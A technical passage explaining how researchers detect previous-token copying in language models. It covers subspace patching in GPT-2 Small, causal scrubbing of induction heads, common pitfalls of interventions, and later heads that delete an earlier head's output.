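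For the residual stream after layer 4 (counting from zero), this produced 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions each. One of the 64-dimensional subspaces mostly tracked the previous token. For the "a" in "under a different licence", the most similar activations in this subspace came from other positions that follow "under". But at "under" itself, the subspace seemed to hold both of the preceding tokens, "copyrighted" and "work".

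The patching test used prompts that open with a clause such as "When Mary and John went to the store" and then describe John giving someone a drink. The model should name the recipient as "Mary". Huang and Hahn ran the model with the first two names swapped and took the activations at the tokens right after those names, here "and" and "went". They inserted these activations into the original run, one subspace at a time. If a subspace holds the previous token, induction heads should now attend to the position after the wrong name, and the model should favour "Mary" less.

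The effect of each patch was measured as the drop in the difference between the scores (logits) of "Mary" and "John", averaged over 1,000 sentences. Patching the previous-token subspace reduced this difference by 3.60, and patching any other subspace reduced it by at most 0.03. When the stream's ordinary coordinates were divided into blocks of the same sizes, the largest effect was 0.39 and several blocks had similar effects.

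They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 when all subspaces have equal effects to 10/11, or about 0.91, when only one of the 11 has any effect. The coefficient was 0.89 in the previous-token test, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary coordinates and 0.36 for a random rotation. Dividing each effect by the size or variance of its subspace made almost no difference, so the result doesn't come from one subspace being unusually large.

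This is strong evidence that GPT-2 Small keeps a usable record of the previous token in a small part of the residual stream. It is slightly weaker because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 training settings by their average score on five tests, including this one. The name swap also isn't a perfect test of the previous token. At "and", it changes only the token directly before, but at "went" it also changes the token three positions back.

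The same hidden state also appears to hold merged phrases. Another subspace mostly encoded the current token, but at the last word of "for a while" it encoded the whole phrase. So copying and merging can coexist in different subspaces, at least after layer 4 of this model. Huang and Hahn also applied the method to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, but their patching tests on those models were about factual knowledge, not the previous token.

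### One copied token or a mixture of several

An effect of 3.60 shows that the copy matters to the model's answer, but not that the induction heads use only the previous token. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested that stronger claim in 2022 using *causal scrubbing*. This method runs the parts of a model that a hypothesis treats as unimportant on a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

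*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this to a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. One first-layer head mostly attends to the previous token, and two second-layer heads perform induction. The researchers selected positions where induction should be useful. The model's loss there was 0.160, rising to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on the other text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap it closed:

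loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

They began with the standard account. An induction head's keys depend only on the previous token, as carried by the previous-token head. Its queries and values depend only on the current token's embedding. They then allowed the heads to use more of the real text:

| What the induction heads can use from the real text | Keys only | Queries only | Values only | All three |
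|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 79% | 51% | 90% | 35% |
| The same tokens, through all first-layer heads | 86% | 76% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for keys and queries | 91% | 87% | 97% | 76% |
| As above, with four first-layer heads running normally for keys and queries | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |

The first three rows take the first layer's attention weights from the other text, so those weights can't depend on the text the model is predicting.

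Interventions on the keys test previous-token copying. Giving the keys only the previous token, copied by the previous-token head alone, recovers 79% of the loss. Letting the other first-layer heads contribute the same token raises this to 86%, so the previous-token head isn't its only source. Adding the current token and the one two back raises it to 91%. The attention weights in this version come from an unrelated text, so the keys are close to a fixed linear mix of nearby tokens. Reaching 97% requires attention weights that depend on the actual text.

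So the keys are mostly a copy of the previous token, with a modest amount of mixing. The standard account does much worse in the combined result, at 35%, mostly because of the queries. Multiplying the three separate results in the first row gives 0.79 × 0.51 × 0.90 = 36%, and the same calculation comes within two percentage points of the combined result in every row. The researchers suggest that the queries need more context because an induction head may look for two matching tokens in a row instead of one.

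The previous-token head also attends to other tokens in predictable cases. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the head at "ve" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". After "a" or "an" it tends to attend two positions back, and at a full stop it often attends to the full stop itself. A more specific hypothesis, which assumes that three of the first-layer heads attend only to the current token, recovered 86% of the loss overall. Adding a simple rule for the previous-token head's exceptions raised this to 89%.

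These percentages can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so they aren't shares of a whole. The other text can add misleading information as well as remove the right information. Recovery is also lower when the researchers count all tokens, not just those where induction helps. Because the model has no MLPs, its results can't show how much a larger model would merge the copy with the current token.

### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

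Scrubbing showed a little redundancy in the keys, and redundancy can make a patching test miss a copying head. Suppose three heads each write the same vector p(i) for the previous token i. If the researcher patches one of them so that it writes p(j), the sum becomes 2p(i) + p(j). A classifier will still predict i, so its accuracy doesn't change even though the patched head supplied a third of the signal. The researcher could detect the copy by patching all three heads together, or by measuring the probability of each token instead of accuracy. When the heads share their weights for finding recent positions, as in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, removing those weights affects all the heads at once.

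Later heads can also compensate for a removed head by changing their outputs. A probe right after the removed head would then get much worse, while the model's final loss would hardly change. To check for this, the researcher can run the model again with the head still removed and the later heads fixed at their original outputs. If the loss now rises, the later heads had been compensating.

A patch at the wrong layer can also appear to have no effect. Huang and Hahn avoided patching the previous token after layer 3 of GPT-2 Small because L4H11, a previous-token head in the next layer, might write the original token again. Patching after layer 5 would be too late for the induction heads in that layer, which would have already used the original copy. After layer 4, the copying heads have finished and the induction heads haven't started. A researcher who didn't know which layers contained these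 heads would have to try every layer before concluding that a patch has no effect.

The opposite mistake is to find an effect that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Huang and Hahn discuss an illusion of this kind that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records the previous token, but no later layer reads it. The second is always zero on real text, but a later layer would respond to a nonzero value. Two texts with different previous tokens give (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Patching the diagonal direction from the second text into the first produces (0, −1), and the later layer responds to the −1. This response never occurs on real text, but it can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the diagonal direction to carry the previous token.

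Huang and Hahn argue that their method would avoid this diagonal split, because the two halves would share too much information. That makes the illusion less likely in their results but doesn't rule it out. A more direct check is to measure how far each patched activation lies from the nearest real one. If that distance is much larger than usual, there is little reason to trust the result.

A probe can also read directions that the model doesn't use. In that case, removing them reduces the probe's accuracy to chance but raises the model's loss no more than removing random directions does. This result would be good evidence that the model doesn't use that copy at that depth, provided that the test texts include cases where the previous token matters. Earlier layers may still have used it.

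Later layers sometimes delete such leftovers. Researchers found a clear example in gelu-4l, a language model with four layers, where several heads in layer 2 remove what head L0H2 writes in layer 0. They measured how much of the head's output b was still present in a later vector a with a projection ratio, which for a single pair of vectors is

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

The ratio was close to 0 before L0H2, rose to about 1 right after it, and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It fell back to near 0 after the attention sublayer of layer 2. This pattern was consistent across 300 texts. Six heads in layer 2 caused this drop. Their outputs had a combined median ratio of −0.903, so together they typically wrote back about 90% of the original vector with its sign reversed.

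To test whether these six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from only the value inputs of the layer 2 heads. Most of the deletion stopped, and much of the original vector remained in the residual stream.

The deletion also makes a common method for measuring a head's contribution to the model's answer misleading. The method multiplies the head's output directly by the unembedding matrix, so it counts everything the head wrote, even though later heads remove most of it. By this measure, L0H2 helped the model predict "State" after "I went to university at Michigan". But replacing the head's input with unrelated text left the measured contribution about the same, so L0H2 could hardly have been using the word "Michigan".

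L0H2 seems to carry information about position, so this example doesn't show that models delete copies of the previous token. But the same test would work on previous-token heads, including those in the Llama models where probe accuracy falls in the early layers. A researcher would subtract the copying head's output from the value inputs of the later heads and re-run the probe. If the accuracy no longer fell, those heads had been deleting the copy. If it still fell, the researcher would test the MLPs next.
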